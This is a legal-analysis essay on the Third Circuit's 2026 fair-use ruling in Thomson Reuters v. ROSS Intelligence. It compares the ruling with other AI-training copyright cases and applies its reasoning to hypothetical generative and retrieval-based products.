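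This explanation works only if *UpCodes* rests on what the company did, not on what it said it wanted. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, objects in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court confused UpCodes's mission with the purpose of its use. If a mission were enough, ROSS could have said that its own was to open up the law, and the two results would be hard to reconcile. Restrepo quoted UpCodes's mission statement, but he said that his conclusion depended on the company's practices, and the outdated standards on its site are better evidence of purpose than a mission statement.

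Necessity is the stronger part of the principle because it distinguishes the cases even if a judge thinks both copiers had new purposes. It also limited what UpCodes could copy. Restrepo warned in a footnote that UpCodes could not reproduce a whole standard just because a building code mentioned it. UpCodes had reason to copy only as much of the standard as the code's wording had made law.

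## Did the court count competition twice?

Competing with Westlaw counted against ROSS under two of the four fair-use factors. It helped show under the first factor that ROSS had copied the headnotes for much the same purpose that Thomson Reuters used them for. It also helped show under the fourth that the copying had damaged Thomson Reuters's market. Critics say that competition belongs only under the fourth factor. They argue that if wanting to compete also determines the purpose of the copying, a competitor loses the two factors that usually matter most before anyone has measured any harm.

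### What *Warhol* says about substitution

The difficulty with this objection is that the Supreme Court itself made substitution part of the first factor. In *Campbell*, the Court asked whether a new work merely takes the place of the original. In *Warhol*, Justice Sotomayor called substitution copyright's "bête noire" and explained that a copy made for the same purpose as the original, or a very similar one, is more likely to replace it. A court applying the first factor therefore has to ask whether the copy can substitute for the original.

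Sotomayor dealt with the overlap in a footnote. Under the first factor, a court considers whether the two works have "substitutable purposes", while under the fourth it considers whether the copy actually replaces the original in the market, or might. The answers usually agree but can differ. A teacher who hands out copies of a chapter may meet some of the demand for the book, which counts against her under the fourth factor, but the first may still favour her. Someone who takes a work into a market its owner never thought of may lose on the first factor and have a closer case on the fourth.

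The same can happen with headnotes. Suppose ROSS's search engine had been so bad that nobody subscribed. ROSS would have copied for the same purpose, but Westlaw would have lost no customers. Or suppose a law professor quoted hundreds of headnotes in a study of editors' mistakes, and embarrassed subscribers left Westlaw because of it. The loss would be real, but it would not turn criticism into legal research. (Under *Campbell*, sales lost to criticism do not count under the fourth factor either.)

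Justice Kagan made much the same complaint as the critics in her *Warhol* dissent. She thought that whether a magazine could use Warhol's picture in place of Goldsmith's was a matter for the fourth factor, which concerns the market for the photograph. A court of appeals can't adopt a dissent, so critics of the ROSS ruling need a narrower argument than the claim that substitution has no place in the first factor.

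In *Warhol*, Justice Sotomayor compared how a photograph and a silkscreen are used in a magazine, not Goldsmith's business with the Foundation's. The critics argue that the courts in ROSS's case erred by comparing the parties' businesses.

### The fourth factor and the final balance

The panel found that ROSS's use had harmed the value of Thomson Reuters's work and its potential markets, according to Justia's summary of the ruling. The terms "potential market" and "value" appear in Section 107, so that wording does not by itself mean that the panel recognised a separate market for AI training data.

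In the district court, Judge Bibas thought it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the headnotes, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by Ballard Spahr). The law firm Baker Botts also discussed a potential licensing market in its account of the appeal argument in June 2026. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, written before the ruling, warned that the Third Circuit might recognise an emerging market for training licences even if nobody had established one yet.

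The panel's scoring differed from the district court's mainly on the third factor.

| Factor | District court, 2025 | Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First: purpose and character | Thomson Reuters (not transformative) | Thomson Reuters (minimally transformative at best) |
| Second: nature of the work | ROSS | ROSS, slightly |
| Third: amount used | ROSS | Thomson Reuters |
| Fourth: effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
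| Result | Not fair use | Not fair use |

Three factors went against ROSS and one went slightly for it, so the balance was not close. Restrepo had asked at oral argument who should win if the factors split two against two, but the panel did not have to answer because it found that the third factor went against ROSS.

This result depended heavily on the first factor. If the panel had found the training highly transformative, it would have measured the amount ROSS took against what was needed to teach a program, and a few thousand short examples might have looked reasonable. ROSS could then have won the third factor, as it did in the district court.

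Any claim for lost training licences would have been weaker too. Courts have generally refused to count fees that an owner might have charged for a transformative use, since otherwise an owner could defeat fair use just by offering to sell permission. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had printed small reproductions of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band. The Second Circuit held that the use was transformative, so the owner of the posters could not claim the lost fee as market harm. Under the same reasoning, Thomson Reuters would have had to rely mostly on the customers that Westlaw lost to ROSS.

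The description of ROSS's purpose affected three factors, so the complaint about double counting may understate the problem. Some of this overlap is how the test is supposed to work, because the third factor depends on the first. But the three findings are not independent reasons for the result, because they all depend on the same description. If that description is wrong, most of the case against ROSS fails.

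The fourth factor raises a separate difficulty because the panel held that ROSS could have written its training questions from free judicial opinions, which means it could have competed with Westlaw without copying. Suppose ROSS took 100 customers from Westlaw and would have taken 95 of them with its own questions. Westlaw then lost only five customers because of the copying. Bove may have had something like this in mind when he told Cendali that the competition seemed a little disconnected from the use. Thomson Reuters could reply that copying the headnotes got ROSS to market sooner and more cheaply, and that ROSS had the burden of proof, so any uncertainty about how many customers it gained by copying counted against it.

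A licence fee might be a better measure of what the headnotes saved ROSS. But Thomson Reuters would not have collected one from ROSS, because it does not license Westlaw to people building a competing platform. An owner who refuses to license today can still have a potential market, but the court then has to decide how likely that market was to develop.

Authors Alliance (2025), in a friend-of-the-court brief supporting ROSS, argued that only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" should count, and that an owner's stated wish to sell licences is not enough. That wording goes back to *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files. The case is an awkward precedent for ROSS, because Texaco lost even though, as with ROSS, nobody outside the company had seen the copies. One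 reason it lost was that publishers had by then set up a way for companies to pay for photocopies.

### Competing users and competing uses

The same brief states the objection to the first-factor reasoning most clearly. Authors Alliance accepted that ROSS and Thomson Reuters offered competing research services, but said the district court had "conflated competing users with competing uses". Thomson Reuters was suing over headnotes, not Westlaw as a whole. The two companies wanted the same customers, but Authors Alliance argued that they used the headnotes differently.

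As an example of real substitution, the group cited *MidlevelU v. ACI Information Group* (2021). ACI ran an index that included the full text of blog articles, so its subscribers had no need to visit the blogs. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the south-east, held that ACI could not rely on fair use. ROSS, by contrast, gave its subscribers no way to read Westlaw's headnotes without going to Westlaw.

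Authors Alliance also listed uses that a test based on business rivalry would endanger. 2 Live Crew and Roy Orbison's publisher were both in the music industry. Google and Oracle both made platforms for programmers. Documentary makers compete for viewers with the owners of the footage they borrow, and literary critics seek the same readers as novelists.

The panel compared what headnotes do for researchers with what ROSS's engine did for them. These examples are good objections to a rule that companies in the same industry have the same purpose, but the panel did not adopt that rule. 2 Live Crew would still do well under the panel's comparison, because people did not listen to Orbison's song to hear someone make fun of it. So would a critic who quotes a novel to argue about it. Documentary makers would have to explain what purpose the footage served in the film, but *Warhol* already required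 that.

Another of the group's examples, that artists learn by sketching other artists' paintings, is harder for the panel. Suppose a young painter copies a living rival's canvases in her studio, learns how the rival handles light, and then sells original paintings to the same collectors. She made the sketches so that she could paint pictures for people to hang on their walls, which is also the purpose of the rival's pictures. She did not need the rival's work either, since she could have studied Vermeer instead. Few people would call her sketches unfair, and she would probably win on the fourth factor, because sketching a painting does not make collectors less interested in it. But if a court judges the sketches by her ultimate purpose, it is not obvious how she would win on the first factor.

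One could answer that the painter took only a technique, while ROSS took the editors' work of matching legal points to passages. But it is hard to say how much of that matching ROSS's program retained.

The critics have a stronger argument when they ask which work ROSS was supposed to replace. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Thomson Reuters's registered copyright covers Westlaw and its content, including the headnotes, which somewhat supports treating the platform as the work. Under the third factor, however, the panel treated each headnote as a complete work. It is hard to imagine a law firm cancelling Westlaw because ROSS had trained on a single headnote, but if the whole platform is the work, ROSS took only a minute fraction of it. Thomson Reuters therefore has a better case if a court measures the amount taken against a single headnote and the harm against the whole platform, and a court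 that does so ought to explain why.

Authors Alliance returned to the case three days after the ruling with Dave Hansen's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). In the subtitle, Hansen accuses the court of getting "merger" wrong and doing "a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, because owning the words would then mean owning the idea. For example, there are only a few short ways to say that a person who signs a contract is bound by it even if he hasn't read it. If the words and the legal point had merged, ROSS would have needed no fair-use defence for copying the words, and its purpose would not have mattered.

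ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### One company or two?

Abraham Kang, a lawyer and computer scientist, and Kunal Patel, a machine-learning specialist, tried to expose the problem by imagining ROSS as two companies (*Brief Amicus Curiae of Abraham Kang, Esq. and Kunal Patel*, 2025). ROSS-Embed turns text into embeddings and sells access to them. ROSS-Search licenses the embeddings to run a search engine over public judicial opinions and never handles a headnote.

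An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real lists are long, but suppose each has only two numbers. The question about the unread lease becomes (0.9, 0.1), the judge's remarks on the unread agreement become (0.8, 0.2), and a passage about appeal deadlines becomes (0.1, 0.9). To compare two texts, the computer multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results. The judge's remarks score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 against the question, and the passage about deadlines scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the engine ranks the judge's remarks first. Training on headnotes would help ROSS-Embed produce numbers that lead to sensible rankings.

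Kang and Patel thought that ROSS-Embed's copying would plainly be transformative and that ROSS-Search would have copied nothing. The technology would be the same as ROSS's, but the way the companies were organised would make it lawful. They concluded that a court should judge the making of the embeddings and consider competition between the finished products under the fourth factor.

Under the panel's reasoning, the split would probably change nothing if ROSS-Embed existed to supply ROSS-Search. The panel asked what the training was for, and it would still be for a legal-research platform. Having one company do the copying and another run the search engine wouldn't help much either, because contractors did the copying in the real case and ROSS was still held responsible for it.

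The answer could change if ROSS-Embed were a genuinely separate business that sold the same embeddings to hospitals, insurers and translators, with a legal search company as one customer among hundreds. Helping lawyers find cases would then be a small part of the purpose of the copying, and ROSS-Embed would have a much better claim to a different purpose. It might still lose, because it would be a commercial copier with no particular need for Westlaw's headnotes. ROSS-Search would probably avoid liability if it had bought a finished product and played no part in the copying, at least if the embeddings did not contain copies of headnotes.

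So similar technology can get different legal treatment, as Kang and Patel said, but it is less clear that this is absurd. In *Warhol*, the same silkscreen might have been lawful on a museum wall but was not excused on a magazine cover. The answer in the hypothetical depends on the range of things the embeddings are for, and the company's paperwork matters only as evidence of that range.

The hypothetical does reveal a gap, though. If a laboratory made embeddings from headnotes purely for research and gave them away, a start-up could later use them to compete with Westlaw without copying anything itself. The laboratory would have had no product in mind when it copied, so a court would have no ultimate purpose to hold against it. Thomson Reuters would face the same competition and might have nobody to sue. But the test that Kang and Patel prefer has a bigger gap. If a court looked only at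 the making of embeddings, even a direct competitor could copy a rival's text freely under the first factor, as long as it turned the text into numbers before using it.

They also argued that ROSS was not really a replacement for Westlaw. It had no citator, a tool that shows whether later courts still follow a decision, and it lacked Westlaw's extensive annotations. They thought large firms were unlikely to cancel Westlaw for it, and that it appealed to people who could not afford Westlaw or wanted a different approach. The missing features do suggest that ROSS was an incomplete substitute. But the claim about price is hard to reconcile with the panel's account of the facts, in which ROSS advertised prices in line with Westlaw's and some law firms switched.

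### What the copying was for

Thomson Reuters's supporters start with the reason for copying. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, which filed a brief with the Writers Guild of America West and others, read *Warhol* as weighing sharply against commercial uses that serve substantially the same purpose as the original. On this view, the first factor should count against copying to build a substitute.

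*Warhol* supports them on this. The Supreme Court told courts to look at objective signs of a use's purpose, including whether it is commercial and "the reasons for copying". Authors Alliance quoted that passage in its brief, but the passage doesn't help ROSS much, because ROSS copied to build an alternative to Westlaw quickly.

The coalition's list of harms was less convincing. Besides lost customers and lost licences, it claimed market dilution, which means flooding a market with new works that compete with the original without copying it. That might describe a program that writes thousands of cheap headnotes, but ROSS's engine wrote nothing. The coalition also called the market for AI training data established. AI companies now pay some publishers for data, but those deals are weak evidence of what Thomson Reuters could have earned when ROSS was building its engine.

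The panel's comparison under the first factor did not depend on the rivalry between ROSS and Westlaw, though the evidence of rivalry made it more vivid. To test the charge of double counting, suppose ROSS had never compared itself with Westlaw in an advertisement and had sold its engine only to small legal clinics that Westlaw did not serve. The headnotes would still help lawyers find cases, and ROSS would still have used them to build a paid service that does the same, without needing these particular headnotes. ROSS would probably still lose the first factor, though it would have a much better argument on the fourth.

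Suppose instead that a legal publisher competing with Westlaw for every customer trained a spam filter for its own office email, using a few thousand headnotes as examples of genuine legal writing. The filter would not help anyone find a case, so on the panel's reasoning the publisher should have a strong claim to a different purpose, despite the rivalry. A court that ruled against it on the first factor because the two companies were rivals would be making the mistake that Authors Alliance described.

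## Does the reasoning reach generative AI?

ROSS's engine could not write its own sentences, whereas most of the pending lawsuits over AI training concern systems that produce text, pictures or music. Montgomery-Reeves noted in her statement of the facts that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to make this point, but that copyright lawyers expected litigants in other AI cases to test the reach of its reasoning almost immediately.

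Thomson Reuters had urged the court to keep the ruling narrow. "This is not a generative AI case," its lawyers wrote in their appeal brief, as quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. That approach was sensible, because judges who thought they were also deciding the fate of ChatGPT might hesitate to rule against a defunct start-up.

### Does the reservation limit the reasoning?

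A court may mention a fact because the result depends on it, or only to explain what happened. One way to tell is to change the fact and see whether the court's reasoning still leads to the same result.

Suppose ROSS's engine had answered the question about the unread lease in its own words: "Probably not. Courts hold tenants to leases they have signed, even unread ones, unless somebody tricked them." The engine would then be generative AI, but it would still help lawyers find and understand the law for a fee, and ROSS could still have written its training questions from free opinions. The panel's reasoning on the first factor would therefore apply equally to this product. ROSS might even be worse off, because the new answer reads somewhat like a headnote.

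So the reservation describes ROSS's product and does not exempt generative systems as a class. It still matters, because a program that writes can do many more jobs than one that retrieves passages. The panel compared what headnotes and ROSS's platform each did for researchers, and the result could be very different for a program that also drafts speeches and fixes spreadsheets. A developer who wants to distinguish the case should point to that range of jobs, since calling a program "generative" does little by itself to set it apart from ROSS's.

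Language models also pose a risk that ROSS did not face, because they sometimes reproduce passages from their training data and show users the protected expression.

### Where the ruling binds

The opinion is precedential, so federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands must follow it, as must later Third Circuit panels. Only the reasoning that the panel needed to reach its result binds them, and lawyers can argue about how much that includes. A judge in Delaware could not hold that a copier wins the first factor merely because nobody sees the copies, but she could still hold that a general-purpose chatbot has a different purpose from a novel, because the panel did not decide that question.

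Delaware matters because many American technology companies are incorporated there, which usually lets copyright owners sue them in the state. Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI in Delaware in 2023, but moved the case to California in 2025 after a long dispute about jurisdiction.

Most of the big cases are in New York and California, which belong to the Second and Ninth Circuits. Judges there may adopt the panel's reasoning if they find it persuasive, but they must first follow their own appeals courts' decisions. In New York, those include *Authors Guild v. Google* (the Google Books decision) and *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts, made them searchable and let business subscribers watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit thought this was somewhat transformative because it helped subscribers find what they wanted, but held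 that it was not fair use because TVEyes was taking revenue that belonged to Fox. A New York judge can therefore rule against a somewhat transformative search product without relying on ROSS's case.

### What two California judges thought training was for

In June 2025, four months after Bibas ruled against ROSS, two federal judges in San Francisco found the training of generative AI highly transformative.

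In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the files in a permanent digital library and used some of them for training. Judge William Alsup said the purpose of the training was to teach a model to generate new text, which he called "quintessentially transformative". He compared the model to an aspiring writer who studies books to produce something different. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books.

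Alsup distinguished ROSS because the company had built a tool that competed with its source, whereas Anthropic had not used novels to build a substitute for them.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria compared the purposes more explicitly, writing that people read the books for entertainment or education, while Meta copied them to train a tool that could generate many kinds of text and perform a wide range of tasks. He also explained that the model learns by predicting a missing word in a piece of text, adjusting according to whether it was right, and repeating this billions or trillions of times. He had no serious doubt that the use was "highly transformative". ROSS's use differs from Meta's under the same comparison, because Westlaw and ROSS were both for legal research.

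But Chhabria was much more worried than Alsup about market harm. He thought a model that can produce endless competing books might harm authors badly even if it copied none of their sentences, and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which Chhabria thought was a poor comparison because schoolchildren can't flood a market. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of this harm.

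| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people use the original for | Reading | Entertainment or education | Finding relevant law |
| What the training was meant to produce | A model that writes new text | A model that performs many tasks | A legal-research platform |
| Did users see the original? | The authors did not allege it | No more than about 50 words of any book | No |
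| How transformative was the training? | Exceedingly | Highly | Minimally at best |
| Was it fair use? | Yes, but keeping pirated copies in the library was not | Yes, on the evidence the authors offered | No |

The developers won and ROSS lost mainly because their products differ. All three companies largely kept the originals from their users, so the privacy of the copies can't explain the different results. Both California judges described the training by the kind of model it would produce, which is close to the panel's method, rather than considering the training alone, as ROSS had wanted the Third Circuit to do.

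The judges disagreed about whether to judge copying by the later use it serves, a question that bears directly on the panel's reasoning. Anthropic argued that it had copied pirated books into its library in order to train models, so the copying should share the purpose of the training. Alsup rejected that argument and treated the library as a separate use, because Anthropic meant to keep the books permanently whether or not it trained on them. In Meta's case, Chhabria held that the downloading was transformative because it made transformative training possible.

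The panel's approach looks more like Chhabria's, since it judged an early step, the training, by the final product. That defeated ROSS, but it could also help a developer whose product has a clearly different purpose, a consequence that may bother copyright owners who otherwise like the panel's approach.

The panel asked whether ROSS could have done without the headnotes, a stricter view of need than either California judge took. Alsup and Chhabria accepted that models learn from large amounts of good writing and that it made sense to copy whole books for this. They did not ask whether a developer needed the plaintiffs' particular books.

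Neither California ruling binds any other judge. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, so the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Alsup's view of training. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine German songs whose lyrics its models had memorised. The court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies. German law has no general fair-use defence, so the decision has little bearing on transformative purpose.

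### Two readings in the OpenAI litigation

The largest test so far is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued both companies that December. Stein received a dozen such cases in April 2025, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news plaintiffs alone assert rights in 10.8 million works.

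In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's output infringes copyright, an issue that never arose for ROSS. He reasoned that a jury could find ChatGPT's detailed summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels substantially similar to the books. He left fair use for later.

In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs filed their motion on 4 September, more than three weeks before the Third Circuit ruled, so only later filings could address the decision. The news publishers filed an opposition on 23 October, arguing that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer questions is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

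The Copyright Alliance had by then claimed the decision as a win for copyright owners. Kevin Madigan of the Alliance published *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) nine days after the ruling. In its brief to Stein, the Alliance cites the Third Circuit when it argues that AI training has no transformative purpose. It also argues that *Warhol* has undermined many of the older decisions that developers rely on, and that Google Books, the image-search cases and the reverse-engineering cases differ from training a chatbot.

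The owners consider it important that the panel focused on what the company was selling rather than on the training. If training is only a means to a product, a developer has to defend what the product does to satisfy the first factor, and can't just describe how a network learns. The publishers told Stein that unlicensed copying had led to products that compete with their work.

This is a fair reading of the method, but it does not decide the result. A court that looks past the training still has to compare purposes, and the judge in *Kadrey* did so and found a large difference. The Copyright Alliance also opens its brief by arguing that earlier fair-use cases do not dictate later ones, even where the uses and technologies are similar. It makes this argument against developers who cite Google Books, but OpenAI can make the same argument about ROSS.

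Developers read the decision as one about a substitute for a particular product. Westlaw and ROSS served the same people for the same task, whereas people use generative models for tasks, such as debugging a program, that they would not use a novel for. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group supporting them, told Stein in an excerpt quoted by Rijo that training a generative model is "among the most clearly transformative uses" a court has considered. It said developers analyse the works and do not copy them for anyone to consume.

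That last argument is weaker after this decision. ROSS also copied works to analyse them, and no customer read a headnote, yet the panel gave this little weight. Developers have a stronger argument when they rely on how many different things their models do.

On 6 November, Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs. Stein had not ruled on fair use when Hendrix wrote on 11 November. Authors Alliance, which had supported ROSS, now supports OpenAI and Microsoft. Matthew Sag, who had criticised Bibas's ruling, filed in support of neither party, but he is one of the 20 filers OpenAI quoted as backing fair use.

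### The Justice Department's statement

OpenAI listed the US government last among its supporters. The Justice Department had told Stein that using copyrighted texts to train generative tools should not expose developers to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

In September 2026, while waiting for a decision, ROSS drew the Third Circuit's attention to a Justice Department statement, probably the same one. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

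If it was the New York statement, Thomson Reuters had an easy answer, because a statement about generative tools does not obviously cover a search engine that generates nothing. ROSS could reply that it would be odd to give more freedom to a company whose model may repeat what it copied than to one whose engine never could. That complaint is reasonable if the danger of training lies in what users see, but it has less force if the issue is whether the copier's product does the same job as the original.

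The government gave its opinion as a non-party, and no court has to adopt it. The panel ruled against ROSS before the end of the month.

### A chatbot trained on novels

Suppose a developer copies a crime writer's novels, along with millions of other works, to train a general-purpose chatbot. A court following the panel's approach would ask what the novels are for, what the chatbot is for, and whether the developer had a good reason for using the novels.

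People read crime novels for the story, while they use the chatbot to write letters, plan holidays, translate menus and occasionally make up a story. These purposes differ much more than ROSS's and Westlaw's did, unless they are described so broadly that both products simply give people something to read. At that level of generality, Westlaw and every law textbook would also share the purpose of selling legal information. The developer should therefore do better than ROSS on the first factor, even though it is just as commercial.

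The answer changes if the company sells an app that writes crime novels to order and trains it on the work of living crime writers. Readers would then use the output for the same purpose as the originals. In its 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the US Copyright Office thought that training like this, on particular types of works to make content for the same audience, was "at best, modestly transformative", which is close to the panel's description of ROSS. It also thought that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative.

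Need is harder to judge here than it was in ROSS's case. The app's developer could train on Arthur Conan Doyle for free, but the app's detectives might then sound Victorian. That gives the developer some reason to want modern novels, but no reason to want any particular writer's. The same is true of the general chatbot. The developer could have done without any single book, so it has a much stronger claim of need if a court considers modern books as a whole than if it considers each one separately.

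The panel did not have to choose between these questions, because ROSS could have worked from free judicial opinions. The choice would matter more for the crime-writing app than for the general chatbot, because the app's purpose is closer to the novels' and it would need a stronger justification under *Warhol*.

### A product that answers questions from journalism

A news product may copy articles at two stages. The developer copies some to train the model. Later, when a user asks a question, the system may search for relevant articles and feed their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This second process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

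Suppose a local newspaper discovers that a city closed a bridge because an inspector found cracks in two supports. A user asks the product why the bridge is closed, and it retrieves the article and explains in three sentences. The product copied the article for the same reason the reporter wrote it, to tell people why the bridge was closed. Their purposes match as closely as those of Westlaw and ROSS, and perhaps more closely, because the user may no longer need the article. By contrast, ROSS sent its users to an opinion that Thomson Reuters did not own.

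The company could answer that nobody owns the facts about the bridge and that a computer has to copy an article to extract them. That argument is a little like *Sega*, but anybody can read the newspaper and report the facts in new words. The software cases failed to help ROSS for much the same reason.

Training is a separate issue, at least for a general chatbot that answers many kinds of questions besides news. In a filing described by Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It agreed that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

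Wikimedia's line is compatible with the panel's reasoning for a product with many uses. It would be harder to defend for a company that trained a model on journalism solely to answer questions about the news, because the training would serve one product with one purpose, as ROSS's did. The news publishers go further than Wikimedia and argue that even OpenAI's general training was not fair use. They can use the panel's method to argue this, but would need to persuade Stein that answering news questions is a large enough part of ChatGPT's purpose.

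### A specialist tool trained on a rival's database

The panel's reasoning applies most directly when a company trains on a competitor's reference work. For example, a medical publisher's pharmacists might read clinical trials and write short notes on which drugs are dangerous together. A start-up might then copy 50,000 of these notes to train a chatbot that tells doctors, in its own words, whether a patient can combine two medicines. The trials are published, so the start-up could have hired its own pharmacists to read them.

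This chatbot generates every sentence it shows, so it falls outside the panel's description of ROSS's system. The start-up would still probably lose on the first factor in the Third Circuit. Doctors would use the chatbot as they use the notes, to check for dangerous combinations. The start-up also copied because that was cheaper than doing the work itself. Anyone may use the facts in the notes, but that was also true of the legal points in Westlaw's headnotes.

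The result is less clear if the developer of a general-purpose model collects the same notes among billions of web pages, because checking medicines would be a tiny part of what the model is for. But if the developer later trained the model further on the notes alone and sold it to hospitals, it would have to defend that extra training separately under *Warhol*, and could not rely on the original model's wide range of uses.

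The difference between these cases gives large developers an advantage. A specialist start-up has one product, so its purpose is easy to identify and match with a rival's. A company with a general-purpose model can argue that no single task was the purpose of the copying, even if the model performs the start-up's task equally well and takes as many customers. The rival publisher would then have to rely more on the fourth factor, under which lost customers count regardless of what else the model can do.

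### What ROSS has done since the ruling

ROSS initially said it intended to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to a statement relayed by PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). On 7 October it told the Third Circuit that it would first seek a rehearing by the full court, and asked for more time. Thomson Reuters did not object, and the clerk gave ROSS until 3 November, as PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026) reported. ROSS then filed its petition.

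A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing, and appeals courts seldom grant one. Bibas is an active Third Circuit judge but can't take part, because federal law bars judges from hearing appeals in cases they tried. If the court agreed to rehear the fair-use question, it would normally vacate the panel's opinion on it, and trial judges in Delaware would no longer have to follow that part while the rehearing was pending.

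If the court denies rehearing, ROSS will have 90 days to petition the Supreme Court. In its request for more time, quoted in PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026), ROSS called this "the first appellate case to address" fair use in AI training. Being first makes the case important, but it may also count against immediate review, because the Supreme Court often waits until appeals courts disagree. The Supreme Court also tends to prefer cases that have ended, and this one has not.

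The rehearing petition keeps the case in the Third Circuit for now. When it returns to Delaware, Bibas will still have to deal with the other headnotes, the Key Number System, and Thomson Reuters's claim that ROSS wrongfully interfered with a contract. Bibas had asked the appeals court whether the Key Number System was original, but the panel declined to answer because ROSS had never disputed the point in its briefs.
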